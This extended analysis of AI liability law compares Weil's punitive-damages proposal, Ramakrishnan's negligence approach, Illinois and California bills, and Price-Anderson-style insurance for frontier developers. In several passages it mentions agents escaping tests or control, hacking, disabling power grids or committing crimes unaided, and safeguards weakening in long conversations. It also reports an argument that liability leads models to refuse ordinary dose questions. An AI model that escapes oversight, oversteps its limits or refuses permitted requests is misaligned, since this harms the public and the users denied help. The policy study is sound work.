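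A jury would also have to estimate a 1-in-100,000 risk of something that has never happened. If it put the chance at 1 in 10,000, the award would be $100 billion. Weil answers that juries can be imprecise as long as they do not err systematically in one direction. He adds that regulators have to estimate the same risk when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury does so after seeing how the system failed. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks regulators could avoid the estimate. But errors would not fully cancel out, because a developer would pay all of an award that is too low but only part of one that exceeds its assets.

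### Precautions that stop only the small accidents

The developer might also be able to buy a $30 million filter that cuts the chance of an accident to 1 in 1,000 without making the disaster less likely. Society would gain $900,000 from the filter. But with the award fixed at $10 billion, the filter would cut the developer's expected payment from $101 million to about $10 million, so the developer would buy it.

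A court that knew about the filter could raise the award to $100 billion because accidents had become ten times rarer. But the developer has only $50 billion, so its expected payment would still fall to $50 million. The filter would therefore be worth buying, and the scheme would give the developer a financial incentive to suppress the warnings.

Weil recognises this danger and proposes that courts award punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. In the clinical trial, training the system not to deceive people would probably reduce both risks. Preventing it from contacting patients would protect the trial but leave the system just as deceptive elsewhere. If that second precaution were the most cost-effective, Weil's condition would rule out punitive damages. The law would then no longer reward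 the wrong precaution, but nobody would pay for the uninsurable risk.

Weil sees no strong reason to expect missing warnings or precautions that reduce only the small risk. He accepts that either problem might call for other policies.

### What compulsory insurance adds

Punitive damages deter a developer only if it can pay them and takes the possibility seriously. Weil would therefore bar a company from deploying a potentially dangerous system unless it had enough insurance or money from investors to cover them. An insurer might be more cautious than an ambitious founder, and the company would have to pay the premium before any accident. Weil admits that this makes his scheme partly ex ante regulation.

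Weil would begin with a low estimate of what insurers can cover. If a company showed that it could buy $100 billion of cover, ordinary damages would deal with harm up to that amount and punitive damages with the risk of anything larger. But some states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying punitive awards. Unless legislators changed that, the policy in the example would cover the $100 million loss but not the $10 billion award.

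### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should remain the main basis of liability for developing and releasing models. He thinks strict liability would make developers hold back useful abilities, because developers receive only part of the benefit of those abilities.

He gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in ten million leads to a suicide and a $5 million claim. Under strict liability, each answer costs the developer 50 cents in expected damages, which is probably more than it earns from the answer, so it trains the model to refuse. Weil would use subsidies to reward the benefits, but a general grant to the developer would not reduce the expected damages from each answer. Only a subsidy for that kind of answer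 would help, and Ramakrishnan doubts that legislators would create such a specific subsidy.

Weil's rule would probably not apply to medicine doses, because it covers only harm from what makes frontier models abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan replies that such a rule needs a boundary that is hard to draw. An ability to attack a power grid without human help might count as abnormally dangerous. An ability to find flaws in sophisticated code less clearly counts, since defenders need it too. He thinks courts would weigh risks against benefits, as they do in negligence cases. He also expects dangerous capabilities to spread, which would make them harder to call uncommon. Publishing a model with hacking skills might then help defenders more than attackers.

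They also disagree about what negligence law can do now. Ramakrishnan quotes a July 2026 manuscript in which Weil argues that negligence has "no purchase" when no known precaution could have prevented a model's behaviour. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a judge wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk to others. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unpredictable. This makes Weil's claim look too strong, but courts have not yet had to decide whether a well-tested frontier model was too dangerous to release.

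Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy comes with numbers. A developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in harm. It can choose one of three sets of precautions:

- a basic one for $10 million, which cuts the risk to 1 percent
- an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5 percent
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1 percent

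Under strict liability, the developer's cheapest choice is the basic set, at $60 million including expected damages. Under negligence, if courts treated the advanced set as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, because spending $50 million would free it from liability. Society would gain most from the comprehensive set, but if courts required that, the developer would choose the basic set and accept the risk of being sued. Negligence does better than strict liability here, but only if courts require less than the comprehensive set.

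That argument concerns damages for the disaster itself, whereas Weil would collect damages after smaller accidents. His punitive damages also don't depend on strict liability. He says courts or legislatures could allow them in ordinary negligence cases, so a state could combine Ramakrishnan's standard of care with Weil's punitive damages for large risks.

Ramakrishnan would change negligence law in two ways that bring him closer to Weil. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, for example by doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts would also extend the duty of care to some financial and emotional harms, and would draw on criminal law and computer-misuse law to decide which ones. Hugging Face might gain more from these changes than from strict liability for physical harm.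 It could use the break-in as evidence of carelessness, and OpenAI would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

### When someone else misuses the model

Weil's comparison with dynamite fits best when the developer itself runs the model, as OpenAI did in its hacking test. When a customer uses the model to attack someone, the developer is more like the company that sold the dynamite. Courts generally refuse to treat selling a dangerous item as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses it. Ramakrishnan cites gun cases in which courts ruled this way.

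The developer could also argue that the attack was a superseding cause, a later, usually unforeseeable act that relieves the earlier party of liability. After the Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the companies they believed had made the fertiliser in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the companies could not have foreseen the bombing.

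Strict liability does not always end when a criminal intervenes. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court still held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings, partly because thieves had broken in before. A developer that protected its model's weights poorly would be in a similar position if someone stole them.

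In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes that courts interpret foreseeability broadly in AI cases. Developers' own publications may already provide much of the evidence that a harm was foreseeable. For example, a company that publishes the results of testing whether its model can help attackers can hardly claim that it did not foresee an attack.

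Ramakrishnan thinks it would be indefensible to excuse developers from all liability for misuse, but he would not make them pay for every case. If a model taught a beginner to program so well that the beginner could rob a digital wallet, Ramakrishnan would not hold the developer liable just for releasing the model. A negligence standard lets a court distinguish that developer from one that did nothing about repeated requests to its model for help with theft.

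Weil told Filan that a victim of harm from an AI model could potentially sue the model's original developer, the firm that fine-tuned it and the firm that deployed it. A judge would decide which of them had done something abnormally dangerous, and negligence would apply to the others. Under current law in many states, the victim could collect the whole loss from any one of the liable companies.

### The US Constitution and the size of the award

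US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which careful developers would not have shown. A legislature could remove that requirement, and Weil thinks state courts could too. Neither can remove the limits on punitive damages that the US Supreme Court has derived from the constitutional right to due process.

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court threw out a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in ordinary damages. It said few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and that when ordinary damages are substantial, an equal punitive award may be the limit. The $10 billion award is 100 times the victims' loss. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the loss, the developer would pay $1 billion in total after an accident. Its expected payment would be $10 million, about a tenth of the expected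 harm. If punitive damages were limited to the amount of the loss, the expected payment would be $2 million.

Weil notes that some precedents support very high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million award for a $19,000 loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim millions. This comes close to awarding damages for a near miss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court said that the potential harm considered in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, and that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all of the $10 trillion in the example would fall on people outside the lawsuit.

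A clear statute might help, because the Court has also objected that defendants lacked fair notice of what they might owe. Legislators could instead collect the money as a civil penalty, but the Constitution also bans excessive fines. Unless the Court changes its position, the catastrophe part of Weil's scheme could probably operate at only a small fraction of the size it needs.

### Who would receive the money

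In Weil's clinical-trial example, the injured participants receive the punitive damages. If the $100 million accident had cost 1,000 people $100,000 each, each would receive $10.1 million. Weil also considers a law that would send part of the money to an AI safety fund. Some states already take a share of punitive awards, and Indiana takes three-quarters. At Indiana's rate, each victim would receive $2.6 million. The developer pays the same amount either way, so the split affects only how much the victims receive and how willing they are to sue.

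The prospect of a large award might have persuaded Hugging Face to go to court. But a person who lost $100,000 might accept a $3 million settlement rather than wait years for a verdict, and the developer would then pay less than a third of what the formula requires.

Victims of the accident would generally do better than under ordinary negligence. They would not have to prove carelessness, compulsory insurance would make their compensation more secure, and lawyers would be more willing to take their cases. They would still need to prove that the model caused the harm. If the award bankrupted the developer, later victims might have to share what was left, although unpaid punitive awards rank behind ordinary claims in a US liquidation.

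If the disaster happened, its victims would receive nothing from these awards, because the money would already have gone to the people hurt in earlier accidents or to the safety fund. The awards would not be compensation in either case, since the accident victims would receive far more than they lost.

### Whether liability should come first

In a 2024 article for Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung wrote that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, should play an important but secondary role. According to Weil, they would use it mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They argued that tort law cannot deal adequately with very large harms, that courts adapt slowly, and that some developers might underestimate the risk or proceed despite it.

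Weil wants liability to be the main tool, with regulation filling the gaps. He argues that officials know too little about frontier models to write good rules, and that rules mostly require practices that already exist. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to invent better practices. Weil proposes a statute announcing the liability rules before the first accident to answer the objection that courts are slow, and compulsory insurance to answer the objection about reckless developers.

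Weil still leaves some problems to regulators. Liability cannot deal with election interference, or with a company that pushes its rivals into a careless race by publishing a model. Developers may be unable to protect their weights from foreign intelligence services without government help. If warning accidents turned out to be unlikely, he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the US does for new drugs.

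Ramakrishnan has become less confident in liability since then. In September 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that the US should regulate AI by building on tort law, because dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that they are emerging and that independent experts or officials must be able to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. Liability can discourage that work, because a test that reveals a danger gives a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew about it. A developer already facing a ruinous claim may also take larger risks, since it has little left to lose.

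He suggests that legislators could use extra damages to penalize secrecy. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay more if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for the same failure. These penalties would depend on what the company had done, so a jury would not have to estimate the probability of a disaster. Ramakrishnan still doubts that the penalties would be enough without regulation.

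Weil's scheme needs the same information, because courts cannot make a developer pay damages for a near miss that stays secret. OpenAI had not disclosed most of the cases in which it lost control of its agents. Those cases suggest that hacking agents may give plenty of warning before a disaster. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen might give none, because the first successful misuse could be the catastrophe.

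## The Illinois bill to shield compliant developers from lawsuits

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026. The bill would have let many frontier developers avoid liability for a catastrophe if they had published their safety plans and followed them, even if their own carelessness had contributed. Lawyers call this kind of protection, which a company earns by meeting stated conditions, a safe harbour. Weil, by contrast, would make frontier developers pay more for catastrophic risks than they do under current law.

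### The terms of the protection

SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing power to train, and it had no revenue test. Its wide definition would have let more companies qualify for protection from lawsuits, whereas a wide definition in most frontier laws puts duties on more companies.

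The bill applied to "critical harm" that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, or do at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to result either from somebody making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

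A developer would not have been liable for such harm if it met three conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model
- it published a transparency report at release, summarising its risk assessments and what it did about them

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so the bill would have excused ordinary negligence.

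The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds, safeguards and security, but the developer could choose all of them, and no outside party had to check them. After release, the developer could have neglected the monitoring it had promised and kept its protection, unless the neglect was reckless. It could also have skipped both documents for a new model if it expected that model not to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

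A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had already signed, or by agreeing to give a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. The developer would have kept its protection even if the agency found its models dangerous. Obeying another state's similar law would also have counted, so companies that complied with California's SB 53 might have qualified without doing anything new.

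The EU and federal options were loosely drafted. A developer that used either would be "deemed" to comply with the whole subsection containing the three conditions. The bill's synopsis suggests that Cunningham meant this to cover only the two documents. But a developer could have argued that signing the EU code excused it from following its own protocol, or even from the condition on recklessness.

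The act would have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. Developers would then have lost their protection in Illinois unless federal law replaced it.

### A careless release and 150 deaths

Suppose a developer's protocol promises to test each model with 200 questions about chemical weapons. The developer asks the questions, publishes the results and releases the model. It is careless, but not reckless, in not also testing long conversations, in which safeguards often weaken. Over several weeks, a man uses the model to make a nerve agent, and he kills 150 people in Chicago.

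Without SB 3444, the families could sue the developer for negligence and perhaps under product liability. They would have to prove that better tests would have led to safeguards that stopped the killer. The developer would argue that the killer's crime broke the chain of causation, as the fertiliser companies successfully did after the Oklahoma City bombing. If the families won and each loss came to $10 million, the total would be $1.5 billion. Illinois lets claimants collect the full award from any defendant with at least 25 percent of the fault, which matters when the killer has no money. If the jury assigned the developer 30 percent, it could have to pay all $1.5 billion. At 20 percent, it would owe about $300 million.

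With SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing. The families could still sue the killer, or a business that had carelessly given him access to the model. They could also apply to the state's fund for crime victims, which pays modest sums. The result changes with the facts:

| Facts | Claims against the developer under SB 3444 |
|---|---|
| The developer followed its protocol, and 150 people died | None |
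| It skipped some of the questions it had promised to ask | Negligence and product liability, unless the EU code or a federal agreement protected it |
| Its managers knew the model could help make nerve agents and ignored the danger | Negligence and product liability, probably with punitive damages |
| The attack killed 90 people and injured nobody else | Negligence and product liability |
| The man used the model to plan an attack with ordinary explosives | Negligence and product liability |

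The developer could therefore owe $900 million for 90 deaths and nothing for 150. A large developer could pay $1.5 billion for the 150 deaths, so the threat of a lawsuit would have given it a reason to test more carefully. A safe harbour weakens deterrence less when the harm is so large that the developer could never pay for most of it.

Courts often apply the law of the place where the injury happened, so the Illinois bill probably would not have stopped families of people killed in Indiana from suing.

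### OpenAI's support and the bill's fate

According to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. It also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) calls this support a notable shift for a company that had mostly opposed restrictive bills.

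A safe harbour for developers that test and publish could ease the fear of lawsuits that, according to Ramakrishnan, discourages safety tests. This is a better argument than the ones OpenAI gave. But SB 53 already required large developers to publish similar documents, so Illinois would have given up its residents' claims for very little additional information.

Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies doing highly dangerous things are usually liable regardless of their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get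 nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Unlike laws on nuclear accidents, the bill also did not guarantee victims payment in exchange for their claims.

Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's record for *SB3444* (2026) shows a series of extended deadlines and no vote. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee, and BillTrack50 (2026) still listed that as the last action in mid-July.

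### The audit law that Illinois passed

Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on July 6. It goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies SB 53's computing threshold, its $500 million revenue test and its definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2028, large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor to check that they comply with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the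 developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

This kind of audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. In the nerve-agent example, the auditor could confirm that the developer had asked all 200 questions without judging whether they were enough.

SB 315 expressly preserves existing rights and remedies, so developers could still be sued and the 150 families would keep all their claims. The bill gives victims no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek its penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The families might still have better evidence under the bill, because the auditor must describe material deviations from the rules. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The public cannot get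 that version through a records request to the state, but a court could order the developer to produce it.

### Ball's licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour with much closer supervision. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would certify them if they met its standards and audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be immune from tort claims over harm from other people's misuse of their models.

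The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning extremely careless. The developer would also remain liable for its own use of a model, including when a model escapes from a test and harms outsiders, so Hugging Face would have kept any claim it had against OpenAI. SB 3444, by contrast, would have protected developers from claims over some crimes a model committed on its own. That is hard to justify, because there may then be no human attacker to share the blame.

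Ball compares frontier models to the telephone and electricity. A fraud victim cannot sue the phone company over a fraudster's calls, although a power company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire. A technology that supports nearly every human activity will contribute to nearly every kind of harm, and Ball thinks no company could pay for all of it. He adds that claimants tend to sue the richest company rather than the one most at fault, and that juries with no expertise would set the first safety standards.

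The comparison has limits, because a phone company cannot easily keep fraudsters from using its network, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Ball also points out that many of the industries with this protection are heavily regulated. That supports shielding developers from liability if they are actually supervised, but not if they only publish plans that nobody checks.

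One objection is that developers would all choose the most lenient private body. Ball replies that the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a body that might certify a careless rival. But if one body certified most of the industry, officials might hesitate to revoke its licence over one company's failure, because doing so would expose all the companies it had certified to lawsuits.

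Another concern is that the private bodies would hire people with financial ties to the companies they certify. Ball suggests making staff sell their investments in those companies, keeping people with recent industry experience off the boards, and limiting the share of staff who come from the industry.

His proposal also leaves some victims without compensation. The Chicago families could not sue a certified developer that had merely been careless. Ball notes that only about half the money awarded in US tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal programme for vaccine injuries. That is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with a compensation fund, but his outline doesn't include one.

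Ball offers two weaker versions. In the first, full protection could apply only below a certain number of deaths or amount of property damage, such as $500 million. Above that limit, developers could lose the protection or have only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume the developer had been careful unless the victim proved otherwise. Protection would therefore weaken as the harm grew, whereas SB 3444 protected developers only once the harm was very large. In the second version, the presumption would replace full protection in every case. The families would then have a chance in court, though Ball expects that some developers would decline to join.

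Because the scheme is voluntary, it can only get developers to take precautions that cost less than the benefits of joining. The hypothetical developer refused to spend $200 million on a precaution because it expected to pay only $50 million in damages without it. Even if all that risk came from misuse, the safe harbour would save the developer at most $50 million, which alone would not persuade it to join a body that required the precaution. Ball also expects certification to help developers win corporate customers, but that would have to be worth another $150 million for this developer to join.

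### What California enacted on auditors

California considered a similar exchange and dropped it. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in suits over injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). BillTrack50 records that a committee held the bill in May 2025. The legislature later removed the presumption, and Governor Newsom signed what remained on September 9, 2026, together with AB 1405.

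The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It doesn't require any company to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Mondaq (2026) calls that phrase unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause probably changes little, since US courts already tend to treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of care but not as proof. A developer sued over the nerve-agent attack could show the jury its audit, and the families could answer that the auditor never looked at long conversations. The clause also applies to companies that modify or use AI systems, so a hospital or an employer could rely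 on an audit just as a frontier developer could.

From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before selling or conducting audits of the controls companies need to comply with California's AI laws, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors may not check their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the client for the matter being audited. Accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. Each audit report must list its limitations, including any gaps in the evidence, and auditors must keep their records for at least ten years.

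These rules could help a court decide how much weight an audit deserves, but AB 1405 contains no provision on liability. It also does not require anyone to publish the audit report. The report goes to the company that ordered it, so a victim might have to sue before seeing it.

On September 18, Newsom ordered the agency to have the registry and the rules for designating verifiers ready during 2027. Mondaq reports that he also asked for recommendations by November 16 on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and on expanding SB 53's incident reporting to cover more cases of loss of control.

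## Nuclear accident insurance as a pattern for AI catastrophes

The Illinois bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits without guaranteeing victims any money. The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, also limits what nuclear companies owe after an accident, but it requires the industry to guarantee a large sum for the victims. Some researchers want a similar arrangement for frontier developers.

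### From the plant's own policy to Congress

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, requires the owners of large plants to buy the most liability insurance they can get on reasonable terms. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, that is currently $500 million per site. A single pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides the cover. A site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.2 percent of the amount insured.

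If an accident costs more than $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess, so a utility in Texas would help pay for an accident in Pennsylvania. Each owner owes up to about $158 million per reactor, which adds $15 billion across the 95 participating reactors. A 5 percent surcharge can bring the total to about $16.3 billion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements* still listed the same basic amounts in July 2026. It also limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year for each accident, so collecting the full $158 million would take more than six years.

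The $16.3 billion is also the cap on the industry's liability. It changes with inflation, the number of reactors and the amount of insurance available. If damages exceed the cap, Congress has promised in the act to take whatever action it finds necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* gives the president 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess and at least one plan for paying it. Congress could tax the nuclear industry to raise the money. But the act names no source of funds, and victims would depend on the politicians in office at the time.

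The court also controls how the money is divided, because early claimants could use it up. Insurers and owners need the court's approval to pay out more than 15 percent of the cap, and the plan for the rest must set money aside for illnesses that appear years later.

The act channels claims towards the plant's owner. A victim might also have a claim against the company that designed the reactor, but the owner's cover pays for that company's liability too. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021), an industry body, calls this the "omnibus" feature and says it makes claims easier to settle. Victims do not have to work out which company was at fault before they can be paid.

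After a severe release of radiation, which the act calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the owner also loses most of its legal defences. It cannot argue that it took reasonable care or that the victim was careless. It also cannot argue that she sued too late if she sued within three years of when she could have discovered the injury and its cause. She must still prove that the accident caused her illness, and the owner can still argue that she failed to limit her losses. The result is close to strict liability, but only up to the cap.

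### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and began advancing money for living expenses while families were still leaving the area. Some families sent back what they had not spent. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. They later settled a class action over economic losses, which US negligence law often leaves uncompensated. The NRC puts the insurers' total payments at about $71 million, including legal costs. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

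The NRC decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the owner kept its legal defences. The shared payments and the promise from Congress remain untested because no US accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance.

The damage from a larger accident could far exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster released radiation from three Japanese reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the cap for a similar US accident would be $47.8 billion, because the shared payments would apply to each of the three reactors. Victims or taxpayers would bear the remaining $42 billion or more.

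Critics call the cap a subsidy, since plant owners never have to pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that victims get their money faster and more reliably than through ordinary lawsuits. In 2021 the NRC advised Congress to extend the act by only ten years, mainly because companies were starting to deploy new types of reactor, as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) reports. Congress extended it by 40 years, to 2065. Legislators who cap liability for a young industry may find the cap hard to remove later.

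### Trout's scheme for frontier developers

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Legislators could define these events by their cost, the type of technical failure, the weapons involved or the damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable, up to a cap, and nobody else would be liable. A hospital that used the model could not be sued over such an event, but ordinary law would still apply to its smaller accidents.

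Developers would have to carry insurance, partly because the damages could exceed their assets. Trout also expects the companies that most underestimate the danger to become the most successful, since they will spend less on caution. A premium makes an optimistic company pay now for a risk it would otherwise ignore. If insurance were voluntary, the riskiest developers would be the most eager to buy it, which would raise the price for everyone.

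He has several reasons for the cap. Bankruptcy already limits what a developer can pay, so a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, would give victims more than they would otherwise get. Insurers would charge prohibitive premiums for unlimited cover. He also thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But doing less may be the right response if a model is dangerous enough. The bankruptcy argument also fails for any developer whose assets exceed the cap.

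For risks too large for any private insurer to cover, Weil proposes punitive damages after smaller accidents, while Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort.

### Dividing a $30 billion loss

Suppose a legislature applied the nuclear pattern to ten frontier developers (the amounts here are invented). Each must carry $2 billion of insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, all ten, including the one responsible, pay up to $1.5 billion each. The liability cap is therefore $17 billion. One developer's agent then escapes from a test and disables several power grids, causing $30 billion in injuries and property damage.

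The insurer pays the first $2 billion and the ten developers pay $15 billion between them. The legislature decides whether to cover the other $13 billion. The table compares this with strict liability and no insurance, assuming that the victims win in court. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Insurer | Responsible developer | Nine other developers | State | Loss left with victims |
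|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme, developer has $10 billion | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| No scheme, developer has $50 billion | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheme, state pays nothing | 2 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 13 |
| Scheme, state pays the rest | 2 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 13 | 0 |

The scheme helps victims of the poorer developer even if the state pays nothing. If the richer developer caused the accident, the scheme would save it $28.5 billion and leave its victims $13 billion worse off unless the state contributed money. The legislature could avoid this by making the responsible developer pay from its own assets before the cap applied.

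Victims might also have to wait. If no developer had to pay more than $300 million a year, collecting the $15 billion would take five years. The state could advance the money and recover it from the developers with interest, as the Price-Anderson Act allows.

The shared payments also change who benefits from safety. Suppose the accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, and a precaution costing $5 million a year would halve it. The expected harm would fall by $15 million a year. The developer's own expected payment would fall by only $750,000, and its premium by about $1 million if the insurer noticed the precaution, so the developer would not take the precaution on its own. But the other nine developers would together save an expected $6.75 million a year, so they would have a reason to demand the precaution or even pay for it.

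US nuclear utilities supervise one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and shares good practice. Trout reports that after managers at one utility ignored warnings, the institute took the warnings to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, leading to the dismissal of the chief executive and chief operating officer. AI developers would find it harder to supervise one another because they compete. Most utilities served separate territories when they founded the institute, whereas an AI company that inspected a rival could learn its secrets or try to delay its next product.

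### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance firm, though he says it did not fund the research.

Insurers can leave part of each loss with the customer, charge riskier customers more, inspect them, or refuse cover unless they take certain precautions. They can also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter laws. Trout finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders, because developers already lose sales when their products hurt customers.

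The type of insurer matters too. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what it finds. It can afford to because it has no competitor for this cover. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays for research to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival with lower prices. Competing insurers may also charge too little to gain market share. Most of the success stories involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers, because those customers benefit directly from fewer accidents.

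Some insurers have helped customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information, without making anyone safer. Negligence law can encourage this. Courts often judge a company by the standards of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may save money by keeping those standards low. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

He expects least from public compensation funds that collect a flat charge. The US fund for oil spills depends mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. He would accept such a fund only alongside strict regulation. Unlike liability insurance, though, a fund could pay victims even when nobody can establish whose model caused the harm.

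Insurers have a mixed record with new dangers. According to Trout, they have priced known risks reasonably well even with little data, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with dangers they had not considered, such as terrorism on the scale of September 11, 2001 and long business closures during the Covid-19 pandemic. After the 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism cover became scarce, so Congress required insurers to offer it and promised that the government would share very large losses. A government backstop like this keeps insurance available, but it can also give insurers less reason to monitor their customers.

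### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout has also come to think that the judgment-proof problem does less to make developers careless than the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover, an amount that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay themselves. Most AI start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI, which investors valued at $300 billion in March 2025 although it was losing billions of dollars a year. By March 2026 its valuation had reached $852 billion, according to Reuters. His conclusion holds for losses that insurers could cover, but not for a $1 trillion catastrophe.

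He compares two possible laws. The first would make many developers and deployers buy policies of about $100 million, and would let insurers exclude catastrophes. He expects it to achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention over many small customers and the largest AI companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries.

The second would apply only to the few frontier developers. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a subsidiary that insured only its parent company.

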